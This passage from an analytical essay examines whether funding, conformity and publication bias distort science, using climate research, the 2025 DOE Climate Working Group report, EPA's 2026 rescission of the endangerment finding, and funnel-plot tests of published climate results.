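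In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) describe "industrial selection," in which a company changes the research itself by funding scientists whose methods already tend to give answers it likes. Scientists use different methods in good faith, so the company doesn't have to persuade anyone to switch. Its money lets the scientists it funds publish more and train more students.

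One example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to heart attack survivors, hoping to prevent sudden death. Researchers who tested the drugs by counting irregular beats found that they worked, and companies wanted to fund this sort of research. Then a large government-funded trial counted deaths instead. Patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

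In a hypothetical field of 100 laboratories, half count heartbeats, half count deaths, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then gives the heartbeat laboratories enough money to publish three. Their share of the papers rises from 50% to 75%. If new laboratories copy the methods they read about most, 75% of the next generation will count heartbeats, and with the same funding they will produce 90% of the papers. A generation later, they will produce 96%. If surveyed, these scientists would sincerely and almost unanimously agree, even though none of them had changed their mind.

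This makes industrial selection harder to rule out than bribery. If a scientist truthfully says that the money never affected their conclusions, that rules out bribery in their case, but the money may still have affected how many scientists share those conclusions.

### Conformity and mistrust

Status can distort research too. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, used a similar simulation in which scientists also like to do what their colleagues do. The value a scientist expects from a treatment is

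expected success rate + *k* × (colleagues who use it − colleagues who don't)

where *k* measures how much they care about fitting in. Take a doctor who believes that A works 50% of the time and B 60%, and whose five colleagues all use A. If *k* is 0.02, A is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 to her and B is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. She uses A, although she thinks B is better. If *k* is 0.005, she uses B.

Her patients lose out, and because she doesn't try B, her colleagues never see how well it works. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to the reception of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna who in 1847 made medical students wash their hands. Deaths from childbed fever in his clinic fell sharply, but other doctors rejected the practice. It is hard to prove whether conformity was the reason.

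Conformity can help when people know different things, because copying the majority pools what they know. The scientists in this model already share their data, so they gain little from copying, and on the whole it makes their communities less accurate. The harm depends on people having to use B to learn about it. If one doctor tested both treatments properly and published the results, the others could learn that B was better while still using A.

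Mistrust can also do damage, because accusations about motives can prolong a disagreement even when money played no part in it. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated honest scientists who give less weight to evidence from colleagues they disagree with. This habit is reasonable, but it can split a community into camps that never converge. Their example is Lyme disease, where doctors disagree about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics. One camp thinks the other are quacks, and the other suspects its opponents of serving industry, though both want to help patients.

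### What makes a funding effect strong

For money to bias a finding, the funder needs a stake in a particular answer. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, wanted it to beat Prozac, whereas a hospital choosing between them would mostly want to know which was better. But a stake isn't enough to guarantee the answer a funder wants. The dairy industry has paid for research that produced evidence against butter.

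The number of funders also matters. In the example of the 100 laboratories, the company's money tripled the output of the laboratories it favoured. If other funders had already been paying every laboratory to publish ten papers a year, the same money would have raised the favoured laboratories' output only from ten to 12. After three rounds they would produce 63% of the papers instead of 96%. This assumes that the other funders don't share the company's preference. If they did, having more funders would not reduce the bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded by industry and others. The two groups of trials may have differed in other ways.

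Noisier data give a funder more misleading results to choose from. If treatment B works 60% of the time, about 17% of studies with ten patients will show it working less than half the time, but under 2% of studies with 100 patients will. To get two misleading results, a company would need about 12 of the small studies, with 120 patients in total, or roughly 12,000 patients in the larger studies. If B worked only 51% of the time, though, even studies with 100 patients would be misleading about 38% of the time.

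Flexible methods make it easier for money and status to change findings, for a similar reason. People writing a review can choose which studies to trust, which may be partly why the gap was so much wider in reviews of passive smoking than in drug trials. Trials also leave some choices open. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024) reports that industry-funded trials in three major medical journals were smaller, and more often compared a drug with a placebo or measured a stand-in for the outcome that patients care about. None of these choices is dishonest, and regulators often accept them.

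Funders' control over research may matter more than the money itself. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Studies that looked only at whether a trial had commercial funding found no clear exaggeration of the treatment's benefits. Studies that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial found that benefits were exaggerated by 12% on average where that risk was high. The question isn't settled, because preliminary figures from a larger project, presented at the Peer Review Congress, suggest that commercial funding in general is associated with an exaggeration of about 10%.

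A funder's most useful kind of control is over what gets published. Kearns and colleagues report that in the 1970s the Sugar Research Foundation stopped funding a project whose early results looked bad for sugar, and didn't disclose those results. Hiding the results of drug trials has become harder since 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which leaves a public record of any that go unpublished. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs was significantly smaller after that, although other transparency rules changed around the same time.

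## Do governments reward agreement?

A drug company always wants its own drug to do well, but an election can change which climate findings a government would prefer. Scientists also estimated the effect of carbon dioxide long before any government had a climate policy. So we can check, at least roughly, whether their conclusions changed to suit their funders.

### Estimates older than the budgets

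In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages. He worked out by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by 5 or 6 °C. He later wrote that a warmer climate would be welcome, especially in cold countries like his own.

Guy Callendar was a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time. In 1938 he used records from about 150 weather stations to estimate that the world had warmed by 0.005 °C a year over the previous half century. He attributed 0.003 °C of this, or 60%, to carbon dioxide from burning fuel. An amateur with no grant had therefore already reached something like the core consensus. He was partly lucky, because later researchers attribute a good deal of that early warming to natural causes. Most of the meteorologists who discussed his paper were unconvinced.

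In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences whether climate models could be trusted. A panel of nine, led by the MIT meteorologist Jule Charney, looked for an overlooked effect that would make the predicted warming negligible and didn't find one.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | 5 to 6 °C | The Stockholm college where he taught physics |
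| 1938 | Callendar | About 2 °C | Nobody |
| 1967 | Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, with an early computer model | About 2.3 °C | A US government laboratory |
| 1979 | Charney's panel | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | The US government |
| 2021 | The IPCC | 2.5 to 4 °C | Many governments |

The large US research budgets came after 1990. If funders had rewarded alarming results, estimates of climate sensitivity should have risen. The central estimate was about 3 °C in both 1979 and 2021. Over the same period, the low end of the range rose by 1 °C and the high end fell by 0.5 °C.

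The early history answers the funding objection for only part of the core consensus. Arrhenius and Charney's panel predicted that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but they did not show that it had caused the warming people had measured. The IPCC first reported a "discernible human influence" in 1995, when climate research was already a large federal programme. A critic can therefore accept Arrhenius's work and still suspect that funding led scientists to attribute the measured warming to humans too quickly.

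### Public money for dissenters

The best-known American dissenters received public money for decades, though they should have struggled to get grants if governments paid for agreement. Lindzen's two co-authors on the iris effect worked at NASA, and the Department of Energy helped pay for his later research on the same idea. John Christy and Roy Spencer, atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, produce a satellite temperature record that for years showed much less warming than thermometers did. NASA gave both men medals for it in 1991, and Spencer says US government agencies have paid for all his research. Curry also held federal grants while she was at Georgia Tech.

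All four were established scientists before they became known as dissenters, so we can infer little from their grants about the prospects of a doctoral student with the same opinions. Curry gave up her tenured post in 2017, saying she no longer knew how to advise young researchers about the field's politics. Dissenters have also faced political pressure. In 2015 the Democratic congressman Raúl Grijalva asked universities for the correspondence and funding details of seven academics, including Christy, Curry and Lindzen. He later conceded that asking for the correspondence was an overreach.

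A fair test would compare how often agencies fund equally good proposals from sceptics and from other researchers. Agencies generally keep rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't easily make this comparison.

Wojick and Michaels suggested that US budgets had neglected the sun in favour of carbon dioxide. But satellites have measured the sun's output since 1978, and NASA spent about $1.5 billion on a single probe that it launched towards the sun in 2018. Much of this work concerns solar storms rather than the climate, but it has produced the measurements needed to test a solar explanation for warming. Most analyses of them find little or no upward trend in the sun's output while the Earth warmed. European governments also fund CLOUD, an experiment at the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva that tests whether cosmic rays help clouds to form, an idea popular with sceptics. The researchers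 found an effect too small to matter much for today's climate.

The team behind ACRIM, a set of NASA solar instruments, reads the satellite data differently and thinks the sun varies more. Curry relies on that team's work when she argues that scientists may have underestimated the sun's part in recent warming. So public money paid for the main evidence on both sides of this dispute.

Grants offer scientists less personal financial gain than their size suggests. The National Science Foundation normally covers at most two months of a professor's salary each year, at the professor's usual rate, across all its grants. A third or fourth grant pays for equipment and students, and may help with promotion, but the professor can't keep the money. In 2024 the median American atmospheric scientist earned about $97,000 and the median petroleum engineer about $141,000, according to the Bureau of Labor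 Statistics.

### What targeted grants change

Governments often announce money for a particular subject in the hope of drawing scientists to it. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, tested whether this works. They matched scientists who had won grants from the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with similar scientists who hadn't, and used text analysis to measure how close each person's publications were to the grant's topic.

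After winning a grant, scientists shifted their research closer to its topic than their matched counterparts did. The shift was largest for grants from ARPA-E, a branch of the Energy Department that tries to attract newcomers to clean energy. It was smaller for general calls for proposals, in which scientists choose their own subject.

This is good evidence for one point made by Lindzen, Curry and the Cato authors, that governments can steer what scientists study. But Popp and colleagues measured which topics scientists worked on. A scientist can switch to batteries because of a grant and still report honestly that a battery doesn't work. They also studied clean energy, where agencies want inventions more than a particular finding about nature.

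Grants that change what scientists study can still give a misleading picture of a field. Suppose grants lead 90 of 100 teams to study the effects of carbon dioxide, leaving 10 to study natural causes of warming. Most papers will then mention human-caused warming, however careful both groups are, and a count of abstracts will reflect this.

Hiding a large natural cause would be much harder. Suppose natural causes really explained most of the warming, and each team that looked had a 20% chance of finding convincing evidence. The chance that at least one of ten independent teams succeeded would be

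1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

and even three teams would have a 49% chance. Lack of money would conceal the answer only if almost nobody were looking, or if other scientists refused to accept what the few found.

### Presidents who resisted the conclusion

George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, in 2001. His White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's work, and Lindzen was one of the 11 scientists who did. They concluded that human activities were raising temperatures and had probably caused most of the warming of recent decades, though they couldn't rule out a significant natural contribution. Lindzen soon complained that the press had ignored the caveats. Later a White House official who had been an oil industry lobbyist edited government climate reports to make them sound less certain. During Bush's eight years in office, the IPCC went from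 calling a mainly human cause "likely" to "very likely".

Donald Trump's first administration published a report in November 2017 that called human activity the dominant cause of recent warming. Scientists had drafted most of the report before he took office, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

His second administration went much further. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump ordered a review of the endangerment finding, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Most federal climate rules depend on the finding.

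Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, then chose five critics of mainstream climate assessments to write a report on the science. They were Christy, Curry, Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick, and the department called them the Climate Working Group. Their 141-page report came out on 29 July 2025, the day EPA proposed to rescind the finding.

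The five concluded that warming from carbon dioxide "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed", as Zhang (2025) reported in *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. They raised doubts about the cause, including Curry's point about the sun, but put more weight on how much harm the warming does and whether it justifies expensive policies. Wright told the *Washington Examiner* that climate change was "a real physical phenomenon", but nowhere near the world's greatest problem. The administration chose the five, and its president calls global warming a hoax, but their report didn't say that it was one.

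Nobody seems to have told the five what to conclude. Spencer said there had been no pressure, according to *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026). McKitrick says in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* that the group demanded and received complete editorial independence. Wright had no need to pressure them, because he had picked people whose published views already suited him. This is industrial selection, except that a government does the selecting instead of a company. The IPCC raises the same worry, since governments nominate most of its authors, but it uses hundreds of them, and the governments want different things.

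### How other scientists responded

More than 85 scientists produced the 439-page *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* in about a month. Its organisers, Dessler and Kopp (2025), accused the working group of cherry-picking evidence, overemphasising uncertainty and misquoting research. In Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, for example, the epidemiologist Kristie Ebi said the group had correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide, but had left out her results on nutrition. In experiments with doubled carbon dioxide, wheat and rice lost about 10% of their protein and 30% of their B vitamins.

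Richard Tol, the economist who had criticised the 97% figure, told Curry that the report was "not your best work" and then joined the review, according to DeSmog's *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal*. Spencer had thought Tol was on their side.

Curry praised the reviewers for "actually behaving like scientists". She thought some contributions were quite good and others restated the "party line". She said she wouldn't change any of the report's conclusions, but she was prepared to change the text. She had already drafted a new paragraph on tornadoes and a subsection on what makes hurricanes costly, and had cut several sentences about the sun.

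Some of the disagreements were about method. The group had written that US tide gauges "in aggregate" show no obvious acceleration in sea level rise, and the reviewers spent 20 pages disputing this. Curry answered by citing a new paper that found no statistically significant acceleration at about 95% of suitable locations worldwide. That doesn't settle a claim about the aggregate, because an acceleration too small to detect at one noisy gauge may be clear in the average of many. If the true acceleration were 0.3 times the typical error at each gauge, a standard test would detect it at only 6% of locations. Averaging 100 gauges with independent errors would detect it about 85% of the time. Real gauges share some of their fluctuations, so averaging would help less, but the paper's result is compatible with either acceleration or no acceleration in the aggregate.

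A similar dispute came up at a public event in Texas in February 2026, where Christy, Koonin and McKitrick debated the climate scientist Andrew Dessler. Koonin argued that climate models disagree with measured temperatures. He also said that allowing for natural variability makes the uncertainty so large that the comparison is almost useless. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Koonin’s Continuing Calumnies*, called this an admission of scientific misconduct. That seems too harsh, since Koonin may just have meant that a comparison with so much uncertainty can't distinguish good models from bad ones. But then it can't show that the models are wrong either.

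Pielke, whom Curry quotes, thought the group was stronger than its critics on his own subjects, emissions scenarios and extreme weather, but expected the balance to differ on other subjects. He complained that the reviewers wouldn't admit the group had got anything right.

The Energy Department's own scientists also criticised the draft. Eight of them reviewed it, and the department has never named them. According to Waldman, one called it "misleading" to discuss carbon dioxide's benefits for plants without its drawbacks, and another called the treatment of climate models an "unjustified (and at worst a biased)" judgement. A reviewer also called Wright hypocritical, because in his foreword he criticised others for mixing science with policy and then did so himself.

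These comments are some of the best evidence against the idea that scientists say what the people paying them want to hear. The reviewers worked for Wright's department or its laboratories and had nothing obvious to gain by annoying him. They were also anonymous, so they couldn't win much admiration outside the department.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which include the National Academy of Sciences, published their own report on 17 September 2025. Their 16-member committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. Harvey and Waldman (2025), in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, reported that the Academies' leaders had warned of about 250 layoffs among 1,100 staff because of cuts to federal research and contracts. The Academies would be unlikely to have volunteered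 for this study if they had been trying to please the federal government, their biggest customer.

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, called the study "a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump Administration". He objected to some of the committee's members and to the use of private donors' money. According to Zhang, the Academies said they had paid for the study from two endowments to keep it independent. The authors included a former consultant to oil and gas companies and a former Chevron fellow, and one of the reviewers had led NOAA for a time under Trump, which answers the objection about members fairly well. The Academies may still have wanted to defend a conclusion they had endorsed before.

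### The lawsuit and the emails

Two campaigning organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the Energy Department in August 2025. The law they sued under requires outside committees advising the government to hold open meetings, share their records and include a fair balance of views. Wright disbanded the group on 3 September, but the case continued. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the law applied to the group and that the group had violated all three requirements, according to a timeline from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

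Young ruled on procedure and didn't decide whether the report's science was right. He had also declined to stop EPA from using it, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*.

McKitrick thinks the law shouldn't have applied, because the group was not asked for policy advice and didn't give any. Young disagreed, pointing to the report's conclusion, which suggested a new approach to climate policy. McKitrick also says that the lawsuit stopped the group from answering public comments or publishing a revised report, so it is wrong to accuse the group of ignoring critics. His complaint is fair, and members have since replied to some critics as individuals.

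The court also made the government hand over the group's records, about 100,000 pages. They support some of McKitrick's account and contradict other parts. In a filing to EPA, the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) quotes an email of 19 April 2025 from Travis Fisher, an Energy Department adviser who organised the work. He told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science "relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". He also promised to do everything in his power to preserve every word they wrote, and said that EPA would see their table of contents but wouldn't send feedback.

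The emails support McKitrick about editorial control, but they are harder to reconcile with his statement that the group was "kept well away" from EPA's reconsideration of the finding. On 24 April Fisher told the group that EPA would wait for their work "and include it in its rulemaking", and he offered to bring them into conversations with EPA's lawyers. Spencer's claim to Waldman that they were "kept in the dark about how our report would be used" is even harder to accept. The emails do confirm McKitrick's statement that the members asked the department to publish their report separately from EPA's proposal.

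Fisher passed messages between EPA and the group. EPA's proposal cited the group's 27 May draft so closely that in July he asked the members to keep everything on the same pages. EPA told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group, which may be true of direct contact.

Spencer wrote in April that he hoped to raise "reasonable scientific doubt" about the 2009 finding. This is troubling because someone who sets out to create doubt has a conclusion in mind before weighing the evidence, though Spencer did say that the doubt would come from almost two decades of new science. He added that if a vote or the number of published papers decided the matter, "we lose the science argument", which only admits that he is in a minority.

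McKitrick says the group was less secretive than the IPCC, which forbids reviewers to share drafts before publication. He is right that the group always intended to publish its draft for comment. But the IPCC names its authors years before a report appears, whereas the public didn't learn that this group existed until July. In June an Energy Department lawyer had urged its members to maintain "silence and restraint".

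In an email to the group, *Review of CWG Report*, Fisher (2025) said he had sent the draft to the eight internal reviewers on a Saturday and wanted comments by the end of Monday. DeSmog reported that the reviewers had two business days, but the email allowed only one. Fisher also had a "hunch" that the group would reject most of the comments. McKitrick told Waldman that the group went through all the comments carefully and revised the draft accordingly.

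DeSmog, a campaigning site, sometimes makes the emails sound worse than they are. It quotes McKitrick as wanting to hold readers' faces in "it" until "their limbs stop twitching". He explains that "it" meant 12 pages of extracts from IPCC reports on extreme weather, which he wanted to keep even at the risk of boring people to death. This fits the end of his sentence, where he says readers will then be receptive to the rest.

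DeSmog also reports that members found little to criticise in the latest US National Climate Assessment, which the department had asked them to attack. Its evidence is an email in which Koonin wrote that there was "very little of the foundational science" in the assessment "amenable to serious scientific critique". He may have been conceding that the basic science was sound, or he may have meant that the assessment, which is mostly about impacts, contained little basic science to discuss.

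### The rule that avoided the science

EPA published its final decision to rescind the endangerment finding on 18 February 2026. The proposal had cited the group's report between 16 and 28 times, depending on who counted. But EPA said in a footnote to *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that it did not rely on either version of the report "for any aspect of this final action".

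The EPA argued instead that the Clean Air Act doesn't let it regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles on the basis of global climate change. It set aside the National Academies' report on similar grounds, calling the repeal a matter of "statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis", according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*.

McKitrick says that EPA neither accepted nor rejected his group's report because the agency had concluded that it lacked the authority to do either. DeSmog says that EPA abandoned the report and was forced into a weaker legal position. The footnote gives the legal reason that McKitrick mentions, but it also cites "concerns raised by some commenters", which he leaves out. DeSmog overstates its case too, since EPA's July 2025 proposal already relied mainly on the legal argument, with the science as a fallback.

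The administration also had tactical reasons to drop the scientific argument. A lawyer told Chemnick that even if it had won on scientific grounds, a later administration could have reinstated the finding, because courts would defer to that administration's experts too. So the footnote doesn't show that EPA's leaders had changed their minds, and the rule says that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis. But Harvard's Jody Freeman expected that keeping the argument would invite a court to say that EPA had ignored overwhelming science.

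EPA also used mainstream climate models for its own purposes. It wanted to show that regulating American vehicles was futile, so it estimated what would happen if all of their greenhouse gas emissions disappeared:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming avoided | 0.013 °C | 0.037 °C |
| Sea level rise avoided | 0.09 cm | 1.40 cm |

EPA then halved the effect to approximate what its 2024 standards would achieve. This gave 0.019 °C by 2100, which EPA described as one percent or less of the total projected change, so the models must have projected something like 2 °C of warming. EPA said it was assuming the models' validity only for this rule. But the argument that American cars make little difference depends on knowing how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, and EPA took that from the science its leaders had questioned.

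### The position in late 2026

Challenges to the rule began on the day EPA published it, and 24 states joined in March. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups sued in June over how EPA had made the decision, arguing in part that the public never had a chance to comment on the new modelling. In late July many of the challengers asked the appeals court to pause the case for the same reason, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026). Menton thinks they want to delay a ruling until there is a Democratic president. A guest author complained in Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that by mid-August the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments.

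Critics also kept up their charges against the National Academies. In September, *The National Academies' climate review must be truly independent* (2026), a guest post on Watts Up With That?, accused "the left" of using a supposed consensus to push its agenda through unchallenged. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee had already urged agencies to get scientific advice from other sources, but gave no examples of errors by the Academies.

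Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to science budgets, but the administration harmed science in other ways. It stopped work on the next National Climate Assessment in April 2025 and took the previous ones offline, and thousands of scientists left the federal government.

None of the scientific bodies involved moved towards the administration's view. The National Academies became more confident, the American Meteorological Society restated that humans are the main cause of modern climate change, and the Energy Department's reviewers criticised the report their own department had commissioned. Such statements are better evidence of what leaders and volunteers think than of what ordinary researchers think. The large studies that count abstracts stop before 2025, and a paper can take a year or two to get from first draft to publication, so it is too early to see a change in the literature.

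Two years is also short compared with a career. A 35-year-old scientist who cares only about grants might expect to apply for them for another 30 years, and a single presidential term covers about 13% of that time. Changing sides for four years and then changing back could be worse than waiting. European, Chinese and Japanese agencies are also still paying for climate research, so the US government has less influence than it would as the only funder. Bush's presidency is a better test because it lasted eight years, and scientists' confidence rose during it.

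Defying an unpopular president can also make a scientist more popular with colleagues, which may have encouraged some of the people who signed the 85-scientist review. In one of the released emails, McKitrick claimed that universities are about 95% Democratic and that panels drawing on them will therefore lean left whoever pays. If he is right, scientists might resist a Republican government out of conviction, even if it cost them their grants. But this is a different argument from the funding one, and it needs its own evidence that politics affects how researchers interpret temperature records.

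The administration has mostly threatened to take money away. This is only half of a test, because it hasn't also offered thousands of scientists generous, long-term grants to look for natural causes of the warming. The results of Popp and colleagues suggest that many would accept such grants and change their topic, but no government has tried to learn whether they would then find that the warming was natural.

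## Do published climate results show bias?

Outsiders rarely see publication bias happen, because researchers don't submit the missing results or editors reject them. But if the bias is common, it leaves a recognisable pattern in the published results, and several teams have looked for that pattern in climate research.

### How missing results leave a trace

Researchers usually check for publication bias with a funnel plot, a chart with one dot for each estimate of some quantity. The horizontal axis shows the size of the estimate and the vertical axis shows its precision. Precise estimates cluster near the true value at the top, while rough ones scatter to both sides at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with low results go unpublished, the lower left of the funnel is missing and the average of the remaining dots is too high.

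For example, suppose an effect's true size is 2 and journals publish an estimate only if it is at least twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). This is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Standard error of the study | Share of studies published | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 16% | 5.1 |

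The rough studies exaggerate because only the lucky ones got into print. Statisticians therefore check whether published estimates rise with their standard errors, by fitting the line

estimate = *c* + *b* × standard error

If no results are missing, *b* should be about zero. If *b* is well above zero, researchers suspect publication bias and use *c*, the result they would expect from a perfectly precise study, as a corrected estimate.

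A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias. Small studies may examine different things from large ones, such as sicker patients. With only a few studies, the lopsidedness may be chance. Some quantities, including climate sensitivity, have errors that grow with the size of the estimate, which tilts the funnel even when researchers publish every result.

### Climate sensitivity

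In *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2015), Reckova and Irsova collected 48 estimates of climate sensitivity from 16 papers published between 2001 and 2013. The estimates ranged from 0.7 to 10.4 °C and averaged 3.27 °C. The left-hand side of the funnel plot, where low estimates would appear, was almost empty, and the simplest version of the test for publication bias gave a *b* of 1.8, which is very high. Correcting for the bias gave a sensitivity between 1.4 and 2.3 °C, depending on the method. Reckova and Irsova preferred a figure of 1.6 °C, about half the uncorrected average.

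This test bears more directly on the core consensus than the other funnel tests do. If 1.6 °C were right, the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C would be much too high, and so would many forecasts. That still wouldn't overturn the consensus, because the carbon dioxide that people have added so far would eventually cause about 0.9 °C of warming.

But the test has a problem. Climate sensitivity is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by the extra energy that the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. When the energy shed per degree is small, the sensitivity is high, and a small error in that energy changes the sensitivity a lot. The five imaginary studies below all use a forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre and have a typical error of 0.3 in the energy shed per degree. The standard error is measured downwards from the sensitivity estimate, as Reckova and Irsova did.

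| Energy shed per degree | Climate sensitivity (°C) | Standard error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| 1.56 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 1.30 | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.94 |
| 0.78 | 5.0 | 1.39 |

The five estimates average 3.3 °C, and nobody has hidden any results. Fitting the line to them still gives a *b* of 2.6 and a "corrected" sensitivity of 1.4 °C.

Reckova and Irsova knew that lopsided error ranges could mislead them, so they added a control for how lopsided each range was. The link between estimates and errors remained. But that control probably doesn't remove the problem, since high estimates would still have larger errors. They also argued that chance alone should have produced a few negative estimates. A negative sensitivity would mean that trapping more heat cools the planet in the long run, so most methods rule it out from the start.

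Some researchers may well have shelved low estimates, but this test can't tell us how many.

### Damages and sea life

In *Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2015) gathered 809 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 101 studies. The social cost of carbon is the value in money of the damage from emitting one more tonne. The average estimate was $290 per tonne of carbon in 2010 dollars, and the median was $99.

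"Selective Reporting and the Social Cost of Carbon" found that researchers were less likely to report estimates of the damage from emitting a ton of carbon when the error range included zero. The evidence for this was stronger in peer-reviewed journals than in unpublished papers. After correction, the average estimate was somewhere between $0 and $134 per ton. The uncorrected average was more than twice the top of that range.

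Moderates expect this kind of result, since researchers have a lot of freedom in these studies. They choose an emissions scenario, a climate sensitivity, a formula for turning degrees into dollars, and a discount rate, which sets how much less a later loss counts. Havranek and colleagues quote the economist Robert Pindyck, who says the models "can be used to obtain almost any result one desires". That freedom also makes the test harder to interpret, because the error ranges come mostly from the researchers' own simulations and not from samples of data. Havranek and colleagues report that lopsided ranges don't explain their finding. They acknowledge that selection could instead favor low estimates, since these are rare and a careful one might be easier to publish.

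Critics also complain that Cook's team did not correct its 97% figure for selective reporting. That is true of any count of abstracts, but a survey such as the one by Myers and colleagues avoids the problem because scientists can give their opinion without publishing anything.

Tests for publication bias in research on plants and animals have had mixed results. Havranek and colleagues list two that found no sign of bias, one on biodiversity loss and one on plants and the animals that eat them. In research on the timing of natural events such as flowering, studies of a single species were more likely to be published if they found an effect, but this bias was minor in studies of many species.

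*No evidence of publication bias in climate change science* (Harlos, Edgell and Hollander, 2016) reports a much larger test, using 1,154 results from 120 articles about experiments on marine life, such as tests of how more acidic water affects shellfish. The funnel plots had no gap near zero, where results should have been missing if researchers had been hiding experiments that found nothing.

However, the test could not have detected a preference for bad news. Some experiments harmed the animals and others helped them, and Harlos and colleagues made all the negative numbers positive so that the two wouldn't cancel out. If journals had rejected every experiment in which an animal thrived, the funnel could have looked just as full.

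Harlos and colleagues did find that articles gave larger effects in their abstracts than in the main text, and that leading journals printed larger effects. They sorted journals by impact factor, which is roughly how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, and measured effects in standard deviations:

| | Average effect in the main text | Average effect in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
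| Journals with an impact factor below 9 | 1.60 | 2.04 |
| Journals with an impact factor above 9 | 2.65 | 5.27 |

The leading journals also tended to publish experiments with smaller samples. If editors picked striking results and some were flukes, the published studies would tend to combine large effects with small samples. An abstract has room for only a few results, so authors in any field put their strongest ones there, but someone who reads only abstracts gets an exaggerated picture.

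Both sides overstated what this study showed. *No publication bias in global climate change research*, a ScienceNordic article by one of the study's researchers, says the study could confirm that "there is no publication bias in climate change research", though it covered only marine experiments, such as those on oysters. The Cato Institute called the larger effects reported in abstracts a reason to re-examine the government's climate assessments, including those behind the endangerment finding. A study of marine experiments can't show whether scientists are biased about the cause of the warming.

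### Hurricanes

Weinkle, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest, Funding Support, and Author Affiliation in Peer-Reviewed Research*, asked more directly whether a paper's findings can be predicted from who funded and wrote it. They took 82 articles from 1994 to 2023 on whether climate change affects the physical characteristics of hurricanes. For each one, they recorded who funded it, where its authors worked and whether anyone declared a conflict of interest. They also recorded whether it found a link with climate change and whether it recommended a policy.

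None of the 331 authors declared a conflict of interest, so the team could not tell whether conflicts affect findings. In her blog post *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in climate change research*, Weinkle writes that she would have expected at least a few declarations, because insurers and firms that model catastrophes have worked with hurricane researchers for decades. She doesn't think the authors were dishonest. She mainly blames unclear disclosure rules and a lack of leadership from scientific societies.

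Journal impact factor and publication date predicted a positive finding. Each extra point of impact factor multiplied the odds by 1.08, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. Publication in 2016 or later multiplied the odds by 17, so if an older article had an even chance of finding a link, a similar newer one would have had about a 95% chance. Articles whose first author worked for a government were more likely to recommend a policy, but government employment was not a reported predictor of a positive finding.

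An earlier version of the paper also reported that funding from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) was associated with positive findings. The Western Journal's *Rigged* used this result to claim that all 331 authors had conflicts of interest and hid them, which the researchers never said. Weinkle's team dropped the NGO result after it proved weak in peer review. Only nine of the cases involved NGO money, and the same author was part of seven of them.

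The jump after 2016 could reflect growing pressure to find a link, but it could also reflect better data, more warming or a change in which questions researchers study. Physicists have a firm reason to expect wetter hurricanes, because air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, but no equally firm reason to expect more hurricanes. Suppose 90% of papers on hurricane rainfall find a link, and 40% of papers on the number of hurricanes do. If rainfall papers go from 20% of the total to 80%, the share of positive findings rises from 50% to 80% without any researcher becoming more biased. Checking this would require comparing old and new papers on the same question.

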